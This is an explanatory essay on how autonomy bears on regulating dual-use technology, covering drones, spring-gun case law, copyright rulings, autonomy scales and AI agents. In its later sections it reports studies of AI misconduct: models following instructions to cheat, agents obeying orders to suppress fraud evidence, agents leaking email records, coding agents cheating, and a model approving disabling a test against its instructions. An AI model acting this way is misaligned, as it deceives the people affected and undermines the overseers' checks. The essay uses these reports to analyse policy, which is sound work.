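# How an artifact's degree of autonomy affects the case for regulating dual-use technology

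## Dual-use tools, autonomy and three kinds of rule

A dual-use technology has both legitimate uses and seriously harmful ones. The term comes from export control, where the two uses were civilian and military, but people now apply it just as often to things with both lawful and criminal uses, such as drones, fertilizer and programs that find security holes. Governments mostly act against people who misuse these technologies and leave the makers alone. That approach assumes that a person decides to cause the harm. Some artifacts can now act without a person deciding each step, though how much they can do alone varies widely. Lawmakers therefore have to work out whether the usual approach still works and, if not, at what degree of autonomy it stops working.

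Small attack drones in the war in Ukraine show the difference on a single airframe. In the plain version, a pilot wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and steers all the way to the target, hence the name first-person-view (FPV) drone. The think-tank study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS) reports that crews swap parts to turn the same FPV platform into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. One such part is a guidance module, which comes installed on the Vyriy-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone that went into mass production in 2025 at 18,500 hryvnias (less than $500). *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) describes the module as "fire-and-forget", meaning that once the target is in view, the onboard computer takes over the steering and keeps going even under radio jamming.

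At this stage, which the drone news site DroneXL (2026) calls level 1 autonomy, a human still picks every target. If the software can pick targets too, the same drone can fly over an area, compare the camera image with the shapes in its recognition software, and dive on a match. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported an attack of this kind. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module sold for robots, and object-recognition code that they could still read. The code is good evidence of what the drone was able to do, but weaker evidence of whether anyone was steering it in the last seconds.

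Autonomy is the extent to which an artifact selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. Capability is what the artifact can accomplish, whoever directs it. A piloted drone and a self-targeting one can carry the same warhead the same distance, but only the second picks its own target. Autonomy and capability aren't fully separate, since a drone that can finish its run on its own under jamming will also hit more often. An inert tool, such as a hammer or a lockpick, has the least autonomy because it does nothing harmful until a person chooses and carries out the act.

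Software varies in autonomy in the same way. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, compare a chatbot that advises a human hacker with a system that carries out the hack itself. The second is an AI agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Both systems might draw on the same knowledge of how to break into a network. Toner and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, with no single line between agents and other systems.

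Which decision the artifact makes also matters. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were navigating by matching camera images of the ground in the 1980s. But people had picked the destination. Engineers and lawyers say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve an action before it happens, and "on the loop" if the artifact acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One machine can combine different arrangements. The pilot of a Vyriy-10-TFL-1 is in the loop for the choice of target but, if jamming has cut the radio link, is neither in nor on the loop for the final approach.

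### Liability, licensing and access

A liability rule determines who pays, or who goes to prison, after harm has happened. It also gives a maker who expects to pay for injuries a reason to prevent them. That incentive weakens when the harm would cost more than the defendant owns, or when nobody can trace who caused it.

A licensing rule forbids making, selling or operating something without prior official permission. An official examines the product or the operator before anything goes wrong, so licensing suits harms that money can't repair. But it imposes delay and paperwork on everybody, including the large majority who would never have hurt anyone.

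Access rules govern who may obtain a technology without changing the technology itself. Export controls are the best-known kind, and identity checks at shop counters are another. The effectiveness of these rules is limited by what the seller knows about the buyer, and they lose most of their effect once people can copy or resell the technology. A government can apply all three kinds of rule to one drone by making the owner pay for a crash, requiring the pilot to hold a certificate, and barring exporters from shipping the guidance module abroad.

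Liability varies in strictness. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose a $100 guard on a machine would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so leaving the guard off is negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, but the formula shows that the victim has to prove there was a precaution worth taking and the defendant did not take it.

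Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. American courts have long applied it to blasting and to keeping wild animals. A blasting company must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall even if it took every sensible precaution, so it has a reason to blast less as well as to blast carefully.

Product liability law combines strict liability and negligence. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. American sellers are strictly liable for manufacturing flaws. For a bad design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to a negligence test. A product is not defective merely because it is dangerous, since some products, such as kitchen knives, have to be dangerous to work.

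An intervening act is a later person's free choice that can break the legal link between an earlier actor and the harm. If a burglar buys a crowbar, the hardware store usually isn't legally responsible for the break-in, because the burglar chose to commit it. But a dealer who hands a gun to a visibly drunk and furious customer can't use the customer's choice as a defense, because that choice was the risk that made the sale careless. Congress wrote a strict version of the doctrine into the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields the gun industry from many lawsuits. When a defective gun goes off through someone's voluntary criminal act, that act counts as the sole legal cause of the injury, so the defect is not a basis for liability.

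### The default for inert tools

The person who misuses an inert tool is responsible for the harm, and its maker usually is not. The best-known American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney had sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because owners were copying films from television broadcasts. The studios wanted damages and an injunction against making and selling the machine. Surveys by both sides found that most owners mainly recorded programs to watch once at a later time and then erase. The Court ruled five to four for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It borrowed the idea from patent law, where a patent owner can't block trade in ordinary goods just because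 some buyers will use them to infringe. A ruling for the studios would have given them control over a machine that they had not invented and that millions of people used harmlessly.

The vote was close. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the justices first voted the other way, and that Justice O'Connor then switched. The facts also helped Sony. Its only contact with Betamax owners was at the sale, so it could not stop them from making a particular copy. The Betamax had a timer that let it record unattended, but the owner chose the program.

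Outside copyright, plaintiffs usually try to show that a company aided and abetted someone else's wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed with 38 others by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family said the companies knew that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms but did too little about it. Aiding and abetting requires a wrongful act by the person the defendant helped, the defendant's general awareness of playing a part in it, and knowing and substantial assistance. The Court unanimously ruled that the family had met the first two requirements but not the third. It called the failure to remove users "passive nonfeasance" and found nothing that tied the platforms to this particular attack.

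The family had also pointed to the recommendation algorithms, which matched the group's videos with likely viewers without any employee deciding on each match. This is the closest any of these cases comes to autonomy. The justices regarded the algorithms as part of the infrastructure, which worked the same way whatever the content. Their view supports only limited conclusions, because a human gunman had still carried out the attack and the ruling may not extend to other facts. Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* summarizes a concurrence in which Justice Jackson called the decision narrow and said that other allegations might end differently.

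Mexico used a similar theory to sue seven American gun manufacturers, accusing them of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to cartel traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes Justice Kagan's opinion at length. Kagan accepted that some such sales take place, that the manufacturers know it, and that Mexico had plausibly alleged they could do more to find the rogue dealers and stop supplying them, but she held that this was not enough. An "ordinary merchant" who knows that some buyers will use the goods to commit crimes is liable only if he promotes the crime and makes it "his own".

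Kagan drew a contrast with Direct Sales, a drug wholesaler whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. It also gave him discounts on the biggest orders after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it about lawbreaking doctors. Morphine has many lawful uses, but Direct Sales lost the merchant's protection through its own conduct.

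On March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court extended the default from products to continuing services. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine justices sided with Cox. Seven held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, and that a plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Grokster, a file-sharing company, had lost on the ground of encouragement in 2005, after courting former users of Napster, a service the courts had effectively shut down.

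Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which buyers would copy films, whereas Cox had the notices and could have stopped serving a known offender. This seems right to me about who could have prevented the infringement, and it will matter for AI because the developer of a commercial agent typically runs it as a service and so resembles Cox more than Sony.

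Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also challenges the default on philosophical grounds, observing that any technology makes some uses easier and therefore more frequent, so designers share responsibility with users. The four rulings are compatible with that view, because each concerns a company's liability for somebody else's wrong and none settles what a maker owes for its own careless design. In the gun case, the justices never reached that question because the 2005 statute ruled out a claim of negligence alone.

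### Inert goods that need a license anyway

Some inert goods are so dangerous that legislators restrict them before anyone misuses them. In the United States, a business needs a federal license to manufacture, import or deal in explosives, and since the Safe Explosives Act of 2002 the buyer needs a license or permit too. In Britain, under the Poisons Act 1972, a member of the public needs a Home Office license to buy certain poisons, including cyanides, and the shopkeeper has to check the license and the customer's photo identification, so the same sale is subject to both a licensing rule and an access rule.

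The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people make bombs, is more finely graded. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12 percent by weight. Member states can license individuals to buy solutions of up to 35 percent, and the general public may not buy anything stronger. This is a threshold on capability, because concentration is a proxy for how much damage a bottle can do. Peroxide has no autonomy, yet buying it can require a license. Anyone who proposes a license for self-targeting drones therefore has to say whether the reason is the targeting or the warhead, because the warhead might justify the license by itself.

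Even the explosives rules presuppose someone who decides to set off the bomb. Aiding and abetting likewise requires a wrongdoer, and an intervening act requires a person to intervene. Suppose a drone selects the wrong truck, or an AI agent makes a ruinous payment that nobody asked for. Somebody launched the drone and somebody instructed the agent, but neither chose the harm. The maker can therefore no longer point to a criminal customer, and the victim can no longer accuse the maker of complicity in a customer's crime. The remaining question is what should follow from the conduct of the developer who built the system, the deployer who put it to work and the user who gave it instructions. Kolt (2025) notes in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* that how tort law will divide the loss among them has yet to be settled. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement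 by internet service provider*, expects the Cox ruling to come up in disputes over "errant AI actors" that nobody designed to stray.

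## Testing whether autonomy adds a reason to regulate

A rule-maker can test whether autonomy matters by holding an artifact's capability fixed, varying only its autonomy, and asking what changes. A reason for regulation that applies equally to a piloted drone and a self-targeting one, such as the size of the warhead, has nothing to do with autonomy. Rule-makers can run this test in practice on many AI agents, because these agents have a setting that makes them stop for approval before they act, and switching it off doesn't change the model's knowledge or skill.

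Some effects are hard to attribute to either autonomy or capability. For example, an agent that never waits for approval finishes sooner. If that is the only reason it is faster, the extra speed counts as an effect of autonomy, even though speed seems like a capability.

People who think autonomy should matter in law rely on five main arguments. The oldest goes back to landowners who rigged guns to shoot trespassers.

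### No one there to refuse or to notice a mistake

A spring gun is an ordinary firearm with a wire running from the trigger to a door or across a path, so that anyone who disturbs the wire fires the gun. The wire removes the person who would have decided to shoot but leaves the gun's power and range unchanged, so the spring-gun cases are an early application of the fixed-capability test.

At first English judges sided with the landowners. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went into a wood to gather nuts, knowing it contained nine or ten spring guns. He trod on a wire and was injured, but lost his claim for damages. The decision caused such a protest that Parliament outlawed most spring guns seven years later. *Bird v Holbrook* was decided in 1828 but concerned an accident from before the statute. After thieves took more than £20 worth of flowers and roots from his garden, Holbrook set a spring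 gun with wires across his tulip beds. It wounded Bird, who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. Bird won, largely because Holbrook had put up no notice. Justice Burrough said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly", and observed that Holbrook could not even have taken Bird into custody had he been there.

The Supreme Court of Iowa relied on the same maxim in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), holding that an owner may use a deadly device only against someone he could lawfully have shot in person. After ten years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, Edward Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when the bedroom door was opened. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court let the verdict stand.

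That rule is also a good objection to treating the absence of a person as a reason to regulate. If a device may do exactly what its owner could lawfully have done in person, then the wired gun and the hand-held gun are legally the same. The Brineys lost because nobody may shoot a thief to protect fruit jars, whether by hand or with a wired gun.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California abandoned this equivalence for criminal cases in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). After a thief took some of his tools, Don Ceballos aimed a loaded .22 pistol at his garage doors and wired it to one of them. A sixteen-year-old pulled the door open and was shot in the face. Neither he nor his fifteen-year-old companion had a gun or a knife. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself. The judges unanimously upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. They reasoned that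 a person on the spot might realize that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers on duty. They added that the old rule makes an owner's guilt depend on who happens to open the door, which gives him no standard to follow when he sets the gun. The court refused to apply that rule even though Ceballos would have lost under it too, since nobody was at home for the boys to threaten.

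Even the tort rule treats a gun fired by a person differently from one fired by a device when someone mistakes an intruder for a threat. A householder who shoots an intruder can escape liability if he reasonably but wrongly believed that his life was in danger. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that the Supreme Court of California quoted, denies that excuse to the owner of a device, who escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous. Replacing the person with a device therefore makes the owner liable for a reasonable mistake, even when the gun and the intruder are the same.

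Having a person present does not guarantee restraint. In an earlier case that Ceballos relied on, a café owner hid in his café after dark and shot a burglar dead without warning, and a California court called the killing justified. It would help to know how often people in that position hold back.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured this for a milder wrong. In one game, a player sees ten die rolls, reports them, and earns one cent per point reported, whether or not the report is true. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent who would report for them. Another 975 people acted as agents, with a bonus for following the instructions, and GPT-4 received the same instructions. In a second game, players could lie about their income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two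 games, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The four language models tested carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

The stakes were a few cents, and the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are long out of date. Current models refuse far more. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that frontier models pass at least 93 percent of tests that check whether they resist a teammate's unsafe request or report misconduct. In a resuscitation test, a surgeon wants the patient shocked while a guide wire is still in a vein, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all refuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, resist the pressure in 75 percent of tests. When frontier models fail, it is mostly because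 they judge that a rule doesn't matter. Opus three times approved a colleague's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It refused every time when the check protected somebody from harm.

Other experiments found much larger differences between models in how often they refuse harmful orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put agents under a chief executive who ordered them to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok-4 obeyed half the time, and GLM 4.7 always obeyed. Agents have a worse record of noticing harms that nobody has pointed out. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) carried out most requests from strangers that looked innocent, and disclosed 124 email records in doing so.

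A hypothetical example shows how much refusals can matter. Suppose a fraud needs ten people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the fraud goes ahead with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If machines that never refuse replace eight of the ten, the probability rises to 0.9², or 81 percent, even though the group has gained no new capabilities.

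These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Colleagues influence each other, and a ringleader picks people who are likely to agree. If the participants always decided alike, the fraud would go ahead 90 percent of the time whether it needed ten of them or two. The result also changes if machines refuse, though one model doing all eight jobs would have to refuse 57 percent of the time to restore the original odds. GPT-5.2 would refuse far more often than that, and GLM 4.7 far less often. But a refused request is easy to repeat. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times gets past a 57 percent refusal rate about 82 percent of the time.

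### No guilty choice between the maker and the harm

The protection that makers get from a criminal customer's choice seems to disappear if the artifact does something that no person chose.

The judges in *Ilott* found a free choice even in the case of a spring gun. Justice Holroyd held that the trespasser, who knew about the guns, had fired the shot himself by stepping on the wire. The Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected this argument in *Johnson v. Patterson*, an 1840 case about a man who scattered poisoned meal to kill his neighbor's fowls. Justice Sherman wrote that a trespasser has no wish to be shot and will avoid it if he can, while the man who set the gun intends exactly what happens. He compared this man to an owner who announces that he will stand in his hundred-acre field and fire at anyone who enters. The trespasser's will has no more to do with the spring gun's shot than with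 the owner's. Sherman therefore attributed the shot to whoever placed the gun, even though the death occurs "without the interposition of any intelligent being".

His reasoning weighs against suing manufacturers, though. Nobody in these cases sued the gunsmith, because someone had always rigged the gun and meant it to fire. Likewise, someone launches each drone and instructs each AI agent. On this view there is still an intervening act, but it happens earlier, at deployment.

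*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between the ends, which the user sets, and the means, many of which the agent picks. The user of a research agent decides what the report is for, and the agent decides which sources to trust and how to weigh them. If a thief tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account, the harm is the end the thief chose, and that choice should protect the maker just as it would protect the seller of a crowbar. This reasoning fails if a shopkeeper tells an agent to cut costs and the agent does it by defrauding a supplier, because the harm lies in the means and no one chose it. Philosophers call the possible result a responsibility gap. California's AB 316 addresses one version of it by barring defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

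Edward Briney wired up the shotgun in his farmhouse himself, so he alone removed the need for a person to pull the trigger. The buyer of a Vyriy-10-TFL-1 gets the guidance module already installed at the factory. A manufacturer that supplies the autonomy has therefore done part of what made Briney responsible.

### Makers and users who foresee less

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) argues that it is difficult or even impossible to predict how an agent will carry out a request. If two researchers ask the same agent how effective climate policy is, one may get an economic analysis and the other a political one. The agent may also use sources other than those its user specified.

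Tort law has never required anyone to foresee the details of a harm. A tiger's keeper can be liable without knowing whom it will bite. Unpredictability also isn't the same thing as autonomy. A spring gun fires without anyone's decision and is completely predictable, whereas a chatbot can give erratic answers to a person who reads every one before acting. In the fixed-capability test, an agent that waits for approval is as erratic as one that doesn't. The difference is again the presence of a person, who sees an odd step before it happens.

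The remaining argument is that autonomy can make negligence hard to prove. Under Learned Hand's formula, the victim has to identify a precaution that was worth taking, which is hard if even the developer can't say why the agent took a harmful step on one run and not on the next. Mukherjee and Chang want tort law to replace such inquiries with strict liability for enterprises or no-fault schemes for particular sectors, which would pay victims without proof of fault. This probably goes too far as a general rule, because many agents keep logs and a precaution such as a missing spending limit is easy to identify.

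Some users would also rather not foresee what a system will do. Köbis and colleagues tested this by assigning 597 people to four versions of the die game. People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups delegated the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed the program in a different way.

| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
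|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. In all three delegated versions the program had the same job of reporting ten numbers, but the person left it a different amount to fill in. This is close to a laboratory version of the fixed-capability test. The dial exaggerates the effect somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and a participant who chose the setting next to it was counted as a partial cheat. However, the pattern held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

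How far this carries over to AI agents depends on how people word their instructions. Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for cheating only about 25 percent of the time, much like those who wrote explicit rules. In the die game, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In the tax game, they intended machines to declare slightly less income than human agents, 82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent. Ordinary language can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. An agent told to "get our costs down by a fifth" has to fill in far more than one told to "pay this invoice on Friday." A court that wanted to discourage willful blindness could hold users to a higher standard of care when their instructions are vague. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier for users to claim they didn't know how the machine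 would interpret their instructions.

### Harm beyond the limits of human labor

Most crime takes time, which limits how much one person can commit. Köbis and colleagues point out that even if people are no more likely to request wrongdoing when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to a person, easier delegation will increase total wrongdoing because people will delegate more often.

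In a second invented example, a confidence trick takes a swindler 40 hours per victim, or one working week. A system takes over 90 percent of the work, which leaves four hours for the swindler, who can now run ten tricks a week. Even if the system succeeds only half as often, the harm rises fivefold. In general, if the system does a share *f* of the work and succeeds at a fraction *s* of the human rate, the harm grows by a factor of *s*/(1 − *f*). At an equal success rate, the factor is 2 when the system does half the work, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so most of the increase comes from automating the last few hours of human work.

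The test can check a skeptic's objection that this is just capability under another name. Printing presses and automatic dialers also let one person do the work of many, and nobody called them autonomous. Suppose the system keeps the same skills and the same halved success rate, but the swindler must read and approve every step, which takes 16 hours per victim. Each scam now takes him 20 hours, so he can run two a week, and at half the success rate he does exactly as much harm as he did by hand. The whole fivefold increase in harm therefore came from not having to read and approve each step.

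Fivefold is still an upper estimate, because besides labor the swindler needs gullible people and bank accounts to receive the money, and banks can use the same kind of system to spot him. The increase would be closer to fivefold where targets are plentiful and a payoff needs no bank, as in some AI-run cyberattacks. The example also shows that an approval step restrains criminals only if they can't remove it. A swindler will click "approve" without reading, or run a downloaded model with no such step.

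### Threats that work only on people

The threat of prison cannot deter a drone as it might deter a burglar. This seems at first to be a weak argument for special rules, since punishment cannot deter a hammer either. Legislators have always aimed their threats at the people around an object. They do the same with corporations, which do not feel a fine but have managers who do.

The threat of punishment can deter a person with a hammer at the moment of harm, but with an autonomous artifact it has to work earlier, on the people who design, configure or deploy it. That can succeed only if those people can change what the artifact will later do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of coding agents that cheat to meet their goals, suggests that they often can. Adding one sentence to the instructions, stating whether the goal or the rules came first, prevented every case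 of cheating. An operator who expected to pay for the damage would have a good reason to add that sentence.

Warnings worked less well for Köbis and colleagues. Most of their models still cheated after a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, but nobody can write such a ban for every possible task in advance. Most human agents in the same experiments didn't cheat in full even without a warning, although they faced no legal penalty for cheating and gave up money by refusing. So replacing a person with a machine removes other restraints besides the fear of punishment.

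Deterrence therefore adds little to the argument about the missing person, but it does give rule-makers a reason to ask whom a threat could still reach. If the operator is anonymous or bankrupt, and the developer released the model for anyone to download, a threat may not reach anyone who can pay.

### The case for ignoring autonomy

Many people reject this test because they think technologies have no moral character of their own and everything depends on how people use them. Philosophers call this the neutrality view. Joseph Pitt defended it in a 2014 essay under the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Evans, Robbins and Bryson, whom Mukherjee and Chang cite as opponents, make a similar claim about AI. They see AI systems, however elaborate they become, as tools because people set their purposes.

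Spring-gun law fits the neutrality view fairly well. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or a trap that can seriously injure the person who springs it, but it doesn't restrict owning a shotgun or wire. However, the neutrality view implies only that some person is always responsible, and that person could be the developer. It is a strong argument against blaming machines, and so against the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", but it doesn't count against holding a manufacturer liable for the autonomy it installed.

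Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals court judge, raised a different objection in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Many cases involve people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow because the principles come from contract, property and tort. He thought the same of a special law for the internet. He warned that legislators who write rules for one technology tend to misunderstand it, and that the technology then changes. This warning applies to rules for autonomy too. Kolt makes the compatible point that developers are releasing AI agents into a world that already has contract, tort and criminal law.

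The spring-gun cases offer some evidence for each side. Iowa had no statute on spring guns in 1971, and its judges reached a sensible result in *Katko* by applying ordinary principles about reasonable force. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, examines what that decision implies for today's machines, an approach Easterbrook would favor. But the ordinary principles of 1820 produced *Ilott*, and Parliament had to pass an act to undo it.

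The special law also proved durable. Its successor, section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, is still in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It covers spring guns, man traps and any "other engine" that could kill or badly injure someone. Almost a century and a half later, as LCCSA's *R v Nigel Philip Cockburn* (2008) records, the Court of Appeal applied those words to a spiked metal object that swung down from a shed roof when someone opened the door. The words could cover this device because the drafters had specified what a device does, not how it works. A rule about autonomy could be drafted the same way, and would then avoid the most serious part of Easterbrook's criticism.

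Another group of skeptics accepts special rules but thinks that capability and severity justify them, not autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route and nobody wants to license it, whereas inert peroxide can require a license. Autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. It can still matter as a multiplier, since in both worked examples it raised the number or likelihood of harmful acts, but five times a trivial harm is still a small harm. The Iowa statute reflects this by requiring both a device that the victim sets off and the possibility of serious injury, so it does not cover a wire that triggers an alarm.

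The hardest objection to answer is that autonomy can make things safer. The best-known case for this rests on the crash records of driverless cars. The models that always refused the fraudulent chief executive also did better than the human agents in the die game, who carried out a substantial share of the dishonest instructions. In such cases, a rule that requires human involvement for its own sake would not protect anyone.

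This objection succeeds wherever the facts support it, and it changes how far the reasoning in *Ceballos* extends. A criminal law textbook's chapter *§ 20.04 Spring Guns* criticizes trap guns because they kill a child as readily as an armed robber and cannot determine whether a warning would be enough. A machine with a camera and a loudspeaker could do better on both counts. The judges objected to the lack of discretion, and a gun triggered by a wire is the extreme case. As machines improve, whether autonomy adds a reason to regulate a particular product depends on how well its discretion compares with that of the person it replaces. The company that replaces the person is best placed to make that comparison, so it is reasonable to require the company to provide it.

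### Which kind of rule each reason supports

The best argument for a licensing rule is that autonomy removes a person who might refuse, but it applies only where the harm is severe and permanent, such as a gunshot to the face, which money cannot undo. Before the product goes on sale, an official can ask for evidence that it refuses and catches mistakes at least as well as the people it replaces. That evidence has to come from watching the system work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* warns developers not to rely on what a model says it would refuse, because agents don't always behave accordingly. The standard is achievable, since two Claude models in that study reported the conflict between their goal and their rules in 238 of 240 episodes. For smaller harms, the Restatement's approach to spring guns is cheaper. It lets people use the device and makes them pay for its mistakes,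 even reasonable ones.

Developers and deployers should be liable for harm that nobody chose, but only when the harm lies in the means the system picked. When the user wanted the harm, the ordinary defense should stand, or every toolmaker would be liable for crimes committed with its tools. Poor foresight supports a narrower change, from negligence to strict liability, in cases where the victim can't reasonably work out which precaution was missing.

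The labor argument applies most directly to deliberate criminals, the people on whom liability and licensing work worst. A swindler who already ignores the law against fraud won't apply for a certificate. He might be stopped if he can't get a system that works unsupervised, so this argument favors access rules for as long as sellers control who gets the product. Deterrence doesn't support a separate rule, but it helps in choosing among the others. A liability rule deters nobody if there is no one who can be sued and can pay damages, and the rule-maker then has to act before the sale.

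## Measuring autonomy and choosing a legal threshold

The reasons for regulating autonomy get stronger as a system does more without a person, so anyone writing a rule on that basis needs a way to measure how much a system does alone. Engineers have proposed scales for this since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT proposed one with ten levels while studying how people and computers could share control of undersea robots. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, suggests one or selects one, but only the person acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without giving the person a chance to stop it, and the levels differ only in how much the person finds out afterwards. At level 10 the computer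 also decides whether to do the job at all.

For a lawyer, the important step is from level 5 to level 6, where the human moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop". At level 6 the machine carries on if the person falls asleep, instead of stopping as it would at level 5.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published a scale of automation for road vehicles since 2014. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car watches the road itself in conditions specified by its maker, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within those conditions, and a level 5 car can go anywhere a human driver could. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and the standard includes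 no test to check them. A high level does not imply a wide operating range, since a driverless taxi that works on only ten streets ranks above a level 2 car that can drive on every motorway in Europe.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's remaining role. Their example is an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. As an operator (level 1), the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator (level 2) splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives advice and asks for changes but may be unable to take over. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer (level 5) receives a finished report and has no control except an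 off switch. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that its capability doesn't determine its autonomy.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, ties liability to a five-level scale of agent autonomy. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close oversight, while a level 5 agent pursues open-ended goals with little human intervention. Liability moves from users to developers as users lose control, but the brief is inconsistent about where this shift begins. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3. In the main text, users remain liable through level 3, and the burden shifts at levels 4 and 5. A statute would have to settle this, because it determines who pays for a level 3 agent's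 mistakes.

### What a single number leaves out

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, writing about weapons for the Center for a New American Security in 2015, pointed out that people use the word "autonomy" for three things: how the human and the machine share command, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it makes. A landmine and a toaster match on the first two, since both run unsupervised once someone has set them and both work by a simple switch, but they differ in the kind of decision they make. The spring guns of the nineteenth century are in the same category as the landmine, and a scale of sophistication would put them near the bottom.

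The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and its operators work together. A single mission also involves many functions, each with its own amount of human control, which can change from hour to hour. No single level describes the Vyriy-10-TFL-1, for example, because its pilot chooses the target and its computer flies the last stretch. Sheridan had already moved in this direction in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed separate ratings for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

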